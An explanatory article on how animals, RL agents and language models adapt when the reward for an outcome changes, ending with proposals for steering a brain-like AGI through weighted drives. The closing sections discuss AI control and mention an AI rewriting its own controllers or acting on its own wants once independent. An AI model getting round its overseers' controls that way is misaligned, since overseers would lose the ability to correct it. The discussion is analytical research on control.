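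Suppose instead that pellets are still worth 10, but the experimenter rewires the lever to release water, which is worth 0 to an agent that isn't thirsty. The table still has a 1 under "pellet", so the agent still values pressing at 10. Each press moves that entry a tenth of the way toward 0, so the agent switches to grooming after the 16th press, just as the agent with cached values would.

If a press no longer produced a pellet, a planner would have to correct only the link from the press to its result. Carvalho and colleagues explain that the successor representation doesn't store individual steps, so a change to one step makes entries in many rows wrong. For example, the row for the corridor outside the chamber would still predict a pellet.

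Even when an agent stores expected outcomes separately from their rewards, a change in reward affects its choices only once it updates its estimate of R. Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats could have had a perfect table of expected outcomes and still worked equally hard for sugar water and dry pellets, because they had not yet learned what each was worth to them when they were thirsty.

### Changed rewards and changed sequences in people

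Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people store expected visits by comparing their responses to two kinds of change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes the design. In the first phase, people see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. In the second phase, each sequence starts from its middle picture, and either the rewards at the ends have swapped or the last pictures have swapped, each keeping its own reward. In the third phase, people say which of the two opening pictures they prefer.

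People never see the opening pictures during the second phase, so ordinary cached values for them can't change. Researchers therefore traditionally treated a change in preference after either swap as a sign of planning. But an agent that stores expected visits should adjust to only one of the swaps. Suppose sequence A initially gives a reward of 10 and sequence B a reward of 1, and later rewards count in full. The three kinds of agent would then value the opening pictures as follows.

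| What the agent uses | After the rewards swap | After the last pictures swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | A 10, B 1 | A 10, B 1 |
| Planning | A 1, B 10 | A 1, B 10 |
| Successor representation | A 1, B 10 | A 10, B 1 |

The last entry is wrong because the row for A's opening picture still lists A's old final picture, which still has a reward of 10. The agent has learned where the middle picture now leads, but it hasn't yet updated the row for the opening picture.

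Momennejad and colleagues found in both of their experiments that people adjusted more after a change in rewards than after a change in the sequence. Planning, caching and a blend of the two all fail to predict this difference. For example, an agent that averaged planned and cached values would value A and B at 5.5 each after either swap.

A pure successor representation doesn't fit either, because people adjusted somewhat to the new sequences. Averaging its values with the planner's fits better. The average is 1 for A and 10 for B after the rewards swap, but 5.5 for each after the pictures swap, so the old preference weakens without reversing. Replay between the phases could have a similar effect by correcting part of the table.

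This conclusion assumes that people learned both changes equally well. Someone who always planned, but remembered the new rewards better than the new order of the pictures, would show the same gap. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (2025) supports the idea of a mixture. In a task that tracked choices from trial to trial, people used both step-by-step planning and stored long-range predictions, and they relied less on the stored predictions when later situations were harder to foresee.

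### A separate value for each kind of reward

A successor representation needs a column for every situation, which is impractical when there are many situations. The agent can shrink it by counting features that many situations share. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, the agent needs to store only how much of each feature it expects, and can apply the weights when it chooses. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that animals do this, with kinds of reward as the features. Millidge used the same idea to explain the salt experiment.

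In their model, the reward in a situation is

R(s) = Σ mᵢ rᵢ(s)

where rᵢ is the amount of one kind of reward, called a reward basis, and mᵢ is how much the animal currently needs it. The animal learns a separate value function Vᵢ for each basis by ordinary temporal-difference learning, as if that were the only reward. To choose, it adds the separate values together, each multiplied by its current weight.

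For a fixed policy, the sum gives exactly the right value. Putting the weighted rewards into the definition of value gives

V(s) = E[Σ mᵢrᵢ(s₁) + γ Σ mᵢrᵢ(s₂) + …]

= Σ mᵢ E[rᵢ(s₁) + γrᵢ(s₂) + …] = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

The second line follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The policy must stay fixed because E averages over the futures that the policy produces, and both lines must refer to the same futures. The proof also assumes that every kind of reward has the same discount γ. Millidge and colleagues note that this may not be true of people, who seem to discount money much more slowly than food.

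The reward basis model adapts quickly because it applies the weights to stored values. Millidge and colleagues compare it with an older model that also keeps separate values but multiplies each reward by the animal's need during learning. In the older model, if a hungry animal has learned a food value of 10 for the lever, that value is still 10 after a large meal and falls only as the animal receives unwanted pellets. In the reward basis model, the stored value also stays at 10, but its weight drops to 0, so the animal immediately stops wanting to press. In a simulation of Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment, the model reproduces the rats' sudden change of behavior. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain could set each weight from the gap between the body's ideal and current levels, so the weight on salt would turn from negative to positive during a rat's first salt shortage.

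Millidge and colleagues compared a reward basis agent with a successor representation agent in a simulated room of 36 squares with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. The valuable object changed after a set number of trials. The two agents performed about equally well, and both did better than ordinary temporal-difference learning, which had to relearn its values after every change. The reward basis agent stored 108 numbers (36 squares × 3 objects), while the successor representation agent stored 1,296 (36 × 36).

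Both agents still needed some retraining after each change. The researchers think this was probably because the agents' estimates were approximate. The agents had also learned those estimates while heading for a different object, so the estimates would have been partly wrong even with unlimited training.

### What dopamine neurons respond to

In the standard theory, all dopamine neurons signal the same difference between predicted and actual reward. If the brain instead learns a separate value for each kind of reward, some neurons should respond more to errors in predicting food and others to errors in predicting drink. Millidge and colleagues found only one published study that had recorded individual dopamine neurons while cues predicted different kinds of reward, and they reanalyzed its data.

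In that study, by Lak and colleagues, a monkey saw one of five pictures and received the matching reward 1.5 seconds later. Three pictures stood for different amounts of juice and two for different amounts of banana. The monkey's favorites were the largest helping of each, so neurons that signal only overall value should have responded strongly to both of those pictures. Across the 19 neurons, however, the responses to the two pictures had a slightly negative correlation, lower than in any of 1,000 reanalyses in which the researchers shuffled the juice and banana trials together. Two neurons clearly fired more slowly when the monkey saw the picture for the large helping of banana.

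In seven of the 19 neurons, the response to value depended on the type of reward, a higher count than in any of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. But every neuron responded to overall value, and most seemed to carry a mixture of food and drink errors. This rules out the simplest version of the model, in which each neuron handles one kind of reward. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network whose neurons carried random mixtures of the two errors, and it still learned the correct values for juice and banana. They call the evidence preliminary because it comes from one monkey.

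Millidge and colleagues also point out that these recordings bear only on how the brain learns values, because the monkey's needs didn't change. To test the weighting, they used an experiment in which rats had one lever for food and another for sucrose, and were then fed their fill of one of these rewards. On the first trial afterwards, the lever for the devalued reward triggered less dopamine release than the other lever when it came out, although it had not yet delivered anything since the feeding. The model reproduces this drop, which standard temporal-difference learning can't. But Millidge and colleagues chose the simulated weights to fit the rats' data, so the match shows only that the model can produce such a pattern.

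Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found the same kind of rapid drop in male rats that had learned cues for food. Eating their fill reduced the rats' dopamine response to the cue before they had experienced the cue and the food together again, whether or not the satiety was specific to the food that the cue predicted. A single weight on all food would explain this, but not why a rat that has filled up on one food still works for another. For that, the brain would need a separate value for each food, or another process alongside the weights.

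Planning and a successor representation would also lower the value of the cue at once, so none of these results favors reward bases over them, and Millidge and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They argue for reward bases, the simpler method, partly from evidence in fruit flies, which have no cortex. In the part of the fly brain that learns about smells, different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events, and most of their connections stay within separate compartments. That layout is close to the simplest version of the model, which the monkey data don't support.

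### Learning only about what is needed

Animals also seem to learn less about rewards that they don't currently need. Millidge and colleagues cite a study in which fish preferred a cue they had first encountered when hungry to an equally palatable one. In another study, animals were trained while full on a cue that predicted food. Their dopamine neurons later responded to the food but not to the cue, as if the animals had not learned the association.

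To account for this, the researchers multiplied each prediction error by the animal's need, which changes the learning rule to

ΔVᵢ = α mᵢ² δᵢ

where δᵢ is the ordinary prediction error for that kind of reward. Because the weight appears squared, a negative weight still produces learning. The rats that hated the strong salt solution could therefore learn how much salt the lever predicted, and use it when they became short of salt. An animal that was merely indifferent to salt, with a weight of 0, would learn nothing about where to find it. The same would be true of an artificial agent built this way. If a component had no weight during training, raising its weight later would have no effect until the agent had learned about it.

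### Expected visits that belong to the old policy

Both methods calculate what the new rewards would be worth if the agent kept behaving as it did before. Carvalho and colleagues give an example in a simulated maze. For a certain square on the shortest route to a goal, an agent that wanders at random has an entry of 0.16, while an agent that takes that route has an entry of 0.66. The second agent has an entry of 0 for squares off the route, so a new reward placed there would not attract it from a distance.

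The lever example shows how this can mislead an agent. Suppose it must first choose between entering the lever chamber and staying outside, where it earns 1. It has always entered and pressed, so the row for entering has a 1 under "pellet" and a 0 under "groomed". When pellets become worthless, the agent calculates that entering is worth 0 and stays outside, although going in to groom is worth 2. Inside the chamber, it would choose grooming immediately, but the row for entering still predicts the outcome of pressing.

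The agent could correct the row by entering and grooming. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of entering would be 2 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) after n visits, which passes 1 on the seventh visit. But the agent has no reason to enter, so it may never make those visits unless it explores or replays them offline. Reward bases have the same problem, since the separate values for entering would be 10 for food and 0 for grooming.

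Frequent goal changes make a table of expected visits harder to keep up to date. In the 2024 study *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, people navigated a simulated museum with rooms grouped into wings and a goal that kept moving. Each new goal called for different choices, so the table would have been constantly out of date, even in people who already knew the museum well.

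Carvalho and colleagues describe a remedy in which the agent keeps a table for each of several policies. When the rewards change, the agent works out the value of every action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the agent outside the chamber had also learned a policy of entering and grooming, it would value entering at 2 and go in. When the new reward is a weighted sum of rewards the agent trained on, this method is guaranteed to do at least as well as every stored policy.

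An agent that stores expected outcomes separately from their rewards may still fall short of the best policy. Suppose it has learned one policy for getting 10 units of food behind a door on the left and another for getting 10 units of water behind a door on the right. A flight of stairs leads to a landing, and beyond the landing is a shelf with 7 units of each. If the agent comes to want food and water equally, the shelf is worth 14. But under both stored policies the agent would turn back at the landing, so it values the stairs at no more than 10 and has no reason to climb them.

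Some methods avoid the dependence on an old policy by limiting the kind of problem they apply to. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses one of these, the default representation, which uses a fixed default way of behaving instead of the agent's trained policy. It also weights each path by the rewards along it. If the agent knows how situations lead to one another, it can then calculate the best values for any set of rewards at the ends of the paths. In the simplest case, where each action leads straight to an end, the value V of the starting point satisfies

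e^(V/λ) = Σ P(z) e^(R(z)/λ)

P(z) is the chance that the agent reaches end z by default, and λ sets the penalty for departing from its default behavior. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent by default presses half the time and grooms half the time. If pellets are worth 10, the best policy is to press more than 99.9 percent of the time. If they are worth 0, the best policy is to press 12 percent of the time, which the agent can calculate without new experience. But the stored part includes the rewards along the way to each end, so it goes out of date when one of those rewards changes.

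Millidge writes in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* that he later realized he had partly rediscovered the mathematics behind such methods with his model. He hopes it will let people blend an agent's trained policies as its goals change. A commenter objects that a driver who half wants to turn left and half wants to turn right should not steer between the two. Another answers that the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, are thought to let one plan through and suppress the others. Adding up values also avoids the problem, because the agent scores each turn and then picks one.

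### Rewards with no stored component

The reward basis model can follow only changes that alter the weights on its existing components. An agent with a single food component can't make pellets worthless and keep ordinary chow attractive just by changing a weight, because both foods count toward the same value. Rats that became ill after eating pellets do make that distinction, so a few innate components can't account for illness experiments on their own. A successor representation with separate columns for pellets and chow can account for them.

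Millidge and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for storing less. They argue that an animal's needs change often but within a familiar range, so a small set of components may cover most of the changes it faces, and that the brain might also learn new components from experience. A deliberate reward edit may fall outside that range. If a designer began to reward an agent for keeping a light on, a successor representation with a column for the lit room could immediately value the paths to that room. A reward basis agent with components only for food and water would have no relevant component to reweight, and would have to learn the light's value one step at a time.

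## Changing the reward of trained AI agents

The designer of an AI agent can change its reward by editing a number in the reward function's code, for example to start rewarding the agent for keeping a light on. Experimenters can't do this with a rat, so they change how much it values an outcome by making it ill, full or thirsty. But large agents store what they have learned in the weights of neural networks, which are numbers that training adjusts. Editing the reward code doesn't change those weights.

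### A reward that shrinks in one place

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the logic of animal and human experiments to test whether a trained agent can adjust to a changed reward. Their agent moves through a space with an exit at each end. At first the east exit gives a reward of 4, the west exit gives 2, and nothing else gives any reward. Once the agent has learned to head east, the researchers cut the east exit's reward to 1.

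This change should reverse the agent's choices almost everywhere. In the simplest version, a grid of 25 by 4 squares, the discount γ is 0.97, so a reward loses half its value over about 23 steps, and a reward twice as large is worth up to 22 extra steps. The agent should therefore go east from nearly every square before the change, when the east reward is 4 and the west reward is 2, and west from nearly every square afterwards, when the east reward is 1.

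The researchers first confine the agent to a small zone around the east exit and train it there on the new reward. They then return it to the whole space and test it from the middle, pausing learning during the test trips. The zone corresponds to the home cage in an illness experiment, and pausing learning corresponds to the extinction test. To turn west on its first test trip, the agent has to combine the new reward with what it learned earlier about the rest of the space.

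If it fails, training continues in the whole space, and its score reflects how long the correction takes:

regret = Σ (1 − f) × Δ

Here f is the share of test trips that reach the west exit in time, Δ is the number of training steps between tests, and the sum covers all the tests. An agent that adjusts immediately has a regret of 0.

On the grid, a planner that learned the layout and recalculated every value had a regret of 0, even when it learned at a tenth of the usual speed. Two model-free methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, had regrets of about 15,000 and 40,000. Some agents with a model did as badly. One that predicted its position five steps ahead had a regret of about 35,000, compared with 1,700 for a similar agent that predicted one step at a time. A five-step prediction is based on how the agent acted in training, when it was heading east. A successor representation has the same weakness.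 But when the agents learned the second task from scratch, the five-step model did better than the one-step model, so an ordinary test of learning speed would have favored the less adaptable agent.

The researchers then tested MuZero, which learns a model and searches it before each move, and had achieved some of the best results on Atari games. In a simulated task with an underpowered car on a hill, MuZero's regret was 2,240 with the best settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero had evidently used some of what it had learned about the rest of the state space, but it still needed retraining there.

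### Where the old reward survives

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test and gave it to two other agents that learn a model, PlaNet and DreamerV2. Each agent controlled a simulated two-jointed arm, seen as small images, and earned reward by holding the tip over one of two targets. When the researchers cut the reward for one target and retrained the agents only near that target, neither adjusted effectively.

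In Daw and colleagues' simulated planner, the pellet's reward was one entry in a table, and changing it changed every later plan. PlaNet and DreamerV2 instead predict rewards with a network trained on a large store of recorded experience, and the records from before the change still contain the old reward.

These records can mislead an agent for thousands of visits. Suppose the store contains 1,000 visits to the east exit, each with a reward of 4. A network that minimizes its squared error will predict the average of the conflicting rewards. After 1,000 more visits with a reward of 1, it predicts 2.5, which is still higher than the west exit's reward of 2. The prediction doesn't fall below 2 until the agent has made more than 2,000 new visits.

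Wan and colleagues therefore also tried emptying the store when the reward changed and refilling it with 50 episodes of random movement. DreamerV2 then learned the correct reward for the changed target, but its predictions elsewhere became badly wrong. It had trained only near that target since the change, and the new training had overwritten what the network had learned about other places, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When the agent kept the old records, it retained what it had learned about other places but continued to overestimate the changed reward, even after it returned to training in the whole space.

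Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues found a way around this dilemma in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023). When a new record comes in and the store already has enough records from nearby, their method deletes the oldest nearby record and keeps those of other places. To judge what counts as nearby, the agent first wanders at random and learns which situations are a step apart. With this method, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted much better to a local change in reward. The researchers acknowledge that random wandering may not cover enough of a more complex environment.

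An agent with an accurate reward predictor may still not change what it does next. PlaNet searches its model each time it chooses an action, so it can use a corrected prediction at once. Dreamer agents, including DreamerV2, instead train a policy in advance, in the style of Dyna. In the training cycle that *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes, the agent starts from a recorded situation and imagines acting from there, while its model predicts each next situation and its reward. The agent then trains its policy on these imagined rewards. After a reward edit, the policy keeps favoring the old goal until it has trained enough on the corrected predictions.

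Whether an agent adapts to a reward change also depends on which situations it updates. In a grid experiment, Wan and colleagues compared two planners with the same kind of model. One updated the value of a randomly chosen square at each step and learned to go to the better exit. The other updated only the square it was on, so it never corrected the values of squares outside the zone where it was retrained. It ended up mostly moving back and forth and earned less than Sarsa, a model-free method that kept collecting the reduced reward at the old exit.

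A single reward edit can therefore leave old information in several parts of an agent:

| What the agent has stored | Just after the reward edit | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded experience | Contains the old rewards | New visits, or scoring the records again |
| Reward predictor | Predicts the old rewards | Training on corrected records |
| Values and policy | Favor the old goal | Further real or imagined training in the situations where the agent must choose |

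Research on outdated experience has continued with newer agents, but much of it concerns changes in how the environment responds to actions rather than changes in reward. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent built on DreamerV3 that monitors its prediction errors. When it detects a change, it discards old experience but keeps the part of the network that interprets its observations. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested simulated walking robots and found that the right amount of old experience to keep depends on both the size of the change and how the experience's age relates to how outdated it is.

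Editing an agent's reward makes only the scores in its old records out of date, and the records are still accurate about what happened. A designer who has the new reward function can therefore correct the scores and keep the records. After damage to a robot's motor, by contrast, old records may be wrong about what an action does.

### Scoring old experience again

Researchers call this relabeling. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, used it in a system that learns its reward function from a teacher while the agent is training. The teacher watches two short clips of the agent's behavior and picks the better one. A network then learns to assign rewards that fit these choices, using the formula

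P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₀) + e^(R₁))

where R₀ and R₁ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 3, the network expects the teacher to prefer the second clip 73 percent of the time.

Every round of comparisons changes the reward function, so the agent in effect goes through a series of reward edits. Each of its stored records contains a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. Lee and colleagues recompute the reward in every record whenever the reward network changes, so the agent learns from the records as if it had always received the new rewards.

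In the lever example, relabeling would change the reward in the stored record of a press from 10 to 0. Replaying that record would then lower the cached value of pressing step by step, as Dyna's imagined presses do. The agent doesn't have to press the lever again, but the cached value changes only when the agent trains on the relabeled record.

PEBBLE also relabels experience that the agent collected before the teacher gave any feedback. During this period, the agent explores and earns reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. Lee and colleagues then replace these rewards with ones based on the teacher's choices. They keep the agent's policy and records but start a new value network, so they don't have to correct values that the agent learned while seeking novelty.

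Lee and colleagues tested how much relabeling helps a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk from 1,400 comparisons. Over ten runs, agents that relabeled their experience performed much better than agents that didn't, and exploring beforehand helped further. This is good evidence that relabeling helps an agent keep up with frequent changes in reward during training. The experiment didn't test suddenly reversing a trained agent's goal, which would be closer to devaluation.

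Relabeling also depends on what the agent recorded. A new reward for keeping a light on can't be added to old records if they don't show whether the light was on. And if the agent never switched it on, no stored action leads to the reward.

### Further training of a finished model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, usually has no reward function available when it replies. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that the reply depends on the model's weights, the text it is given and a random draw among the possible words. During training, a reward is a score for the model's output, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

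If a developer edits the reward function but does no further training, the deployed model will behave as before. To change its behavior, the developer has to train it further under the new reward or put information about the change into the text it reads.

Further training may not remove what an agent learned under the old reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with small maze agents, partly because developers train language models in several stages. Each maze contained an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red ring. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. They trained 12 agents on different objects for 3 million steps each, then trained copies of every agent on each of eight goals for another 3 million steps, producing 96 retrained agents.

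They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes for each pair. Many of the objects were new to the agents. The agents' choices were consistent enough that scores calculated from three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would favor in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

The retrained agents still valued the color and shape of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it would have otherwise.

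Brown and Young explain this with a model in which a few underlying values change during training. In a simplified version, an object's appeal is the value of its color plus the value of its shape, and training raises the goal's appeal to 4 by adding equally to both. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 2. If the goal then becomes a red ring, red already provides 2 of the 4 points, so training adds 1 to red and 1 to ring. The red ring is now worth 4, but the red diamond is worth 5 because red has risen to 3 and diamond has stayed at 2. The agent therefore prefers the old goal even though it has learned to reach the new one.

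The agents in this comparison never saw the old goal during retraining, so they couldn't learn that reaching it now earned no reward. Their continued preference for it therefore isn't evidence that they would ignore such a loss. This retraining resembles giving a rat a new lever in a different chamber and later testing it with both levers. Some agents in another group of 190 did train with an unrewarded object in the maze, but Brown and Young's evidence of persistence comes from agents trained without one. To remove an old preference, a developer may need to train the agent in situations where it can act on that preference and get no reward.

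These agents were small networks that learned only to find objects, so the experiment can't show how much a large language model would keep of its earlier training. But the same problem could arise if a model's new training covered only some of the situations in which it had learned the old behavior.

Telling a model about a new goal is quicker than retraining it, but the old goal can still influence it. *Technical Report* (2025) examined the goals that language-model agents managing simulated stock portfolios stated after a switch between two goals, such as maximizing profit and minimizing emissions. When the switch alone led an agent to state a goal different from its assigned one, it almost always described a mixture of the assigned and competing goals. Only GPT-4o mini ever stated the competing goal outright. The agents' stated goals may not match how they traded, and the experiment changed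 their instructions rather than their training rewards.

### A devaluation test for language models

Schulz and Scheuber propose a test that would be much closer to the animal experiments. They are interested in obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people may continue an action because their goal-directed control is weak or their habits are unusually strong. They suggest training identical copies of a language-model agent to respond to cues for rewards, one briefly and another for much longer. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to 0 in a separate phase or by telling the agent. The agent gets no feedback during the final test, as in an extinction test.

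The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | If goal-directed control is weak | If habit is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Short or long training | The agent persists about equally after either | The agent persists only after long training |
| Asking which response earns which outcome | The agent's knowledge is poor | The agent's knowledge is intact |
| Disabling the link from cue to response | The agent still persists | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

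Silently devaluing an outcome for a language model is difficult because reward training can also change the response being tested. A rat can learn that a pellet is bad by eating one it didn't work for. In a language model, reward training makes the outputs that earned a score more or less likely. If the outcome appears without the agent producing anything, training has no output to adjust. If the agent has to repeat its original response to get the outcome, it learns directly that the response is no longer rewarded, which a devaluation test is supposed to prevent. An experimenter could have the agent earn the outcome through a different response and then test the original one.

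Telling the agent about the change avoids this problem, since it can combine that information with what it knows about its responses as it works out a reply. Schulz and Scheuber cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text. But a model trained on descriptions of habits might continue or stop responding because those descriptions lead it to expect that behavior.

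One proposed check is to give an untrained copy the training history in words and see whether it behaves like the trained agent. Another is to ask independent language models to predict the result from a description of the input. Schulz and Scheuber tried the second check on an experiment in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about trauma and lower after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted both changes. The original result therefore couldn't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing familiar text, and a devaluation result could have the same weakness.

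The last test in the table is more informative because it changes the network but not the text it reads. It requires an agent whose habitual and goal-directed parts can be told apart. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues built such an agent in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), though it isn't a language model. It has a simple network that learns frequent responses and a more flexible one that can override it. Training rewards the agent for earning points and penalizes it for complexity in the simple network and for disagreement between the two networks.

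Moskovitz and colleagues trained this agent to press a lever for reward, then delivered rewards whether or not it pressed. The longer it had trained, the longer it kept pressing. Practice had made the simple network strongly favor pressing, and the penalty for disagreement discouraged the flexible network from doing anything else. Removing the simple network reduced this persistence, much as quieting the dorsolateral striatum did in Manusky and colleagues' mice. But the experiment changed the effect of pressing, not the value of the reward, so it wasn't a devaluation test. Schulz and Scheuber note that the parts of most current language models are too entangled for an experimenter to disable one in this way.

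Schulz and Scheuber have not run their proposed devaluation test. The closest result they report comes from an earlier experiment by Schulz, also published in 2026. It used pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. If the two copies were equally likely to learn faster, this would happen about once in 65,000 experiments.

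A model's reward history can therefore have lasting effects on its weights that change how it learns from later rewards. Two models with the same record of actions and rewards might need different amounts of training to adjust to the same reward change. But the experiment measured how quickly the copies learned something new, so it doesn't show whether either copy would stop working for an outcome that had become worthless.

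## Editing the reward code of a brain-like AGI

Byrnes, who studies rat experiments for clues to how people might control future AI, thinks researchers may build artificial general intelligence (AGI) using the learning methods of the human brain. An AGI could invent technologies or run a company. A chatbot usually runs without its reward function after training, but a brain-like AGI would keep its reward function and continue learning from it while it worked. Nobody has built one, so any account of how it would respond to a change in its reward function is a prediction.

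*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two learning processes that would run side by side. One updates the AGI's world model from observations. The other updates its value function, and so its desires, by something like temporal-difference learning. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes only a person's world model, while trying a new activity and enjoying it also gives them a desire for it.

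Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that the reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has a huge influence. If a board-game program gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, training makes it better at winning. If a programmer swaps the two numbers before training, the same process produces an expert at losing. But swapping them in a finished champion would not by itself change its stored values, which would still be estimates of how likely it was to win.

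### A planner that consults its learned values

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would generally rate a complex plan with its learned value function, whereas Daw and colleagues' simulated planner looked up each outcome's current reward. The AGI's reward function responds after the plan is carried out, and this corrects the value function for later plans. An agent that learned its values under the old code can therefore keep making new, clever plans for the old goal.

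The AGI might even carry out a plan that it correctly predicts will earn nothing under the new code. The prediction comes from its model of the world, while the plan's rating comes from the value function, which past rewards have trained. Byrnes illustrates this with cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, and he has read how it acts on the brain, but he is more or less indifferent to the thought of taking it, because people become addicted by using cocaine rather than by reading about it.

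Being told something can sometimes change how people feel. In experiments described earlier, volunteers startled more at a warning signal once they heard that an unpleasant stimulus would return, and players of the piglet game felt less warmly about a fuel when the goal of the game changed. But those volunteers had already felt the stimulus, and the players already wanted the prize. They learned a new connection to an outcome whose value they already knew. A reward edit leaves such connections unchanged and changes the reward for the outcome, so telling an AGI about the edit is closer to telling Byrnes about cocaine.

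An AGI that wanted reward for its own sake would be an exception, because it would treat the new code as information about how to get what it wanted and change its plans at once. Byrnes thinks most people have a weak desire of this kind, the wish to feel good, among many other desires.

### Real-time steering

Byrnes proposes a design in which one kind of edit would take effect immediately. The AGI would learn a separate value function for each of its drives, such as curiosity or doing what its supervisor wants. Programmers would write a short, readable rule to combine these functions, perhaps as a weighted sum like the one in the reward basis model of Millidge and colleagues. Byrnes calls changing the weights "real-time steering."

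Suppose the AGI is choosing between investigating an odd result, which has a value of 8 for curiosity and 1 for helpfulness, and finishing a report for its supervisor, which has values of 2 and 5. If both weights are 1, the investigation has the higher total, 9 to 7. If the programmers cut the weight on curiosity to 0.5, the report has the higher total, 6 to 5. An AGI that had stored only the original totals, 9 and 7, could not work this out and would discover the change only as it collected rewards.

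The separate values would also let programmers see which drive makes a plan attractive, even if they don't understand the plan. An AGI might like a way of brainstorming because it helps prove theorems, which helps fix code, and so on through many steps until it reaches something a drive rewards. Byrnes considers this a limited substitute for real insight into an AGI's thinking, since it answers only the questions the designers built in.

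He compares the weights to a car's steering wheel, which is safe only if the car responds to it immediately. He notes that a driver can see where the car is going, but people may struggle to tell what an AGI is trying to do. He doesn't claim to have a plan for adjusting the weights.

Byrnes mentions nausea as evidence that brains can do something similar. Even the idea of cake becomes mildly unpleasant to someone who feels very sick. People who are tired or angry can also temporarily lose interest in long-held goals. These cases show that a passing state can affect distant plans, but people have been in these states many times before, so a single value function could have learned what things are worth in each one. Rats had to eat the pellets on a full stomach before fullness affected their lever pressing, which suggests that their drives couldn't steer a distant action without that experience.

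Byrnes's account of the brain fits this. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he estimates that the general prediction of how well things will go occupies perhaps 20 percent of the extended striatum (the striatum and some neighboring structures) in rodents. Each of the hundreds of specific bodily predictions occupies a tiny fraction of one percent, and they mostly fade when an outcome is more than a few seconds away. In a January 2026 update, he allows that some of them reach further ahead in people. After Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, for example, the thought of eating one would probably have nauseated him. An AGI with a long-range value function for every drive would still be easier to steer than a rat, and less like a brain in that respect.

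Designers could instead keep one value function and give it the current weights as an extra input, much as a rat feels its own thirst. A comment on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* helps to show the limits of this approach. If the odds on three slot machines sometimes change without warning, a gambler chooses badly after each change until he has learned the new odds. He makes the same mistakes for the same reason if the odds are fixed but the machines pay out food, friendship and rest, and his needs change without his noticing. A light showing the odds, or a feeling of hunger, would help him, but he would still have to learn what each signal means for his choices. An AGI with the weights as an input would face a similar problem whenever programmers chose a setting it had never worked under.

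### Hunger as proof that control is possible

Millidge thinks the daily cycle of hunger and fullness shows that a simple outside controller can change what a capable learner pursues while its behavior stays coherent. In mammals, this controller is mostly the hypothalamus, which uses simple feedback loops to direct the much larger and more powerful cortex.

He suggests building similar controllers around artificial agents. These controllers could correct a mistaken reward function, limit how hard an agent pursues its goals, or stop it from acting when it is very unsure what its reward function favors. He also hopes that large neural networks represent situations in a nearly linear form, which would make it easier to blend the policies they learn, but he calls the evidence for this at large scale speculative.

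Another advantage of hunger, according to Millidge, is that it can be satisfied. An animal wants only enough food, and an agent with a limited goal has less reason to gather power than one that always wants more. A commenter replies that agents that settle for a good enough result can, in theory, also tend to seek power, but doubts that this argument applies to everyday behavior of this kind.

Hunger is better evidence that flexible goals are possible than that they are safe. An animal can't rewrite its hypothalamus, and Millidge acknowledges that people sometimes get around theirs. People with bulimia eat and then vomit, which satisfies some of their hunger without the calories. He expects that many people would remove the loops that stop pleasure from lasting if they could, and an AI may be able to change its own code more easily than people can change their brains.

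Another commenter accepts that flexible goals are useful but sees little gain in safety. The commenter argues that someone who controls an agent can give it a new goal, but an agent that has gained independence will do whatever it wants. Millidge answers that people very rarely defy their basic needs. He thinks they are less faithful to moral ideals because the hypothalamus has no direct drive for them. Byrnes disagrees, and traces compassion and concern for social norms to innate drives. If he is right, those drives are a better model for an AGI than hunger, because they lead to behavior closer to what people would want from it.

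### Four edits to one agent

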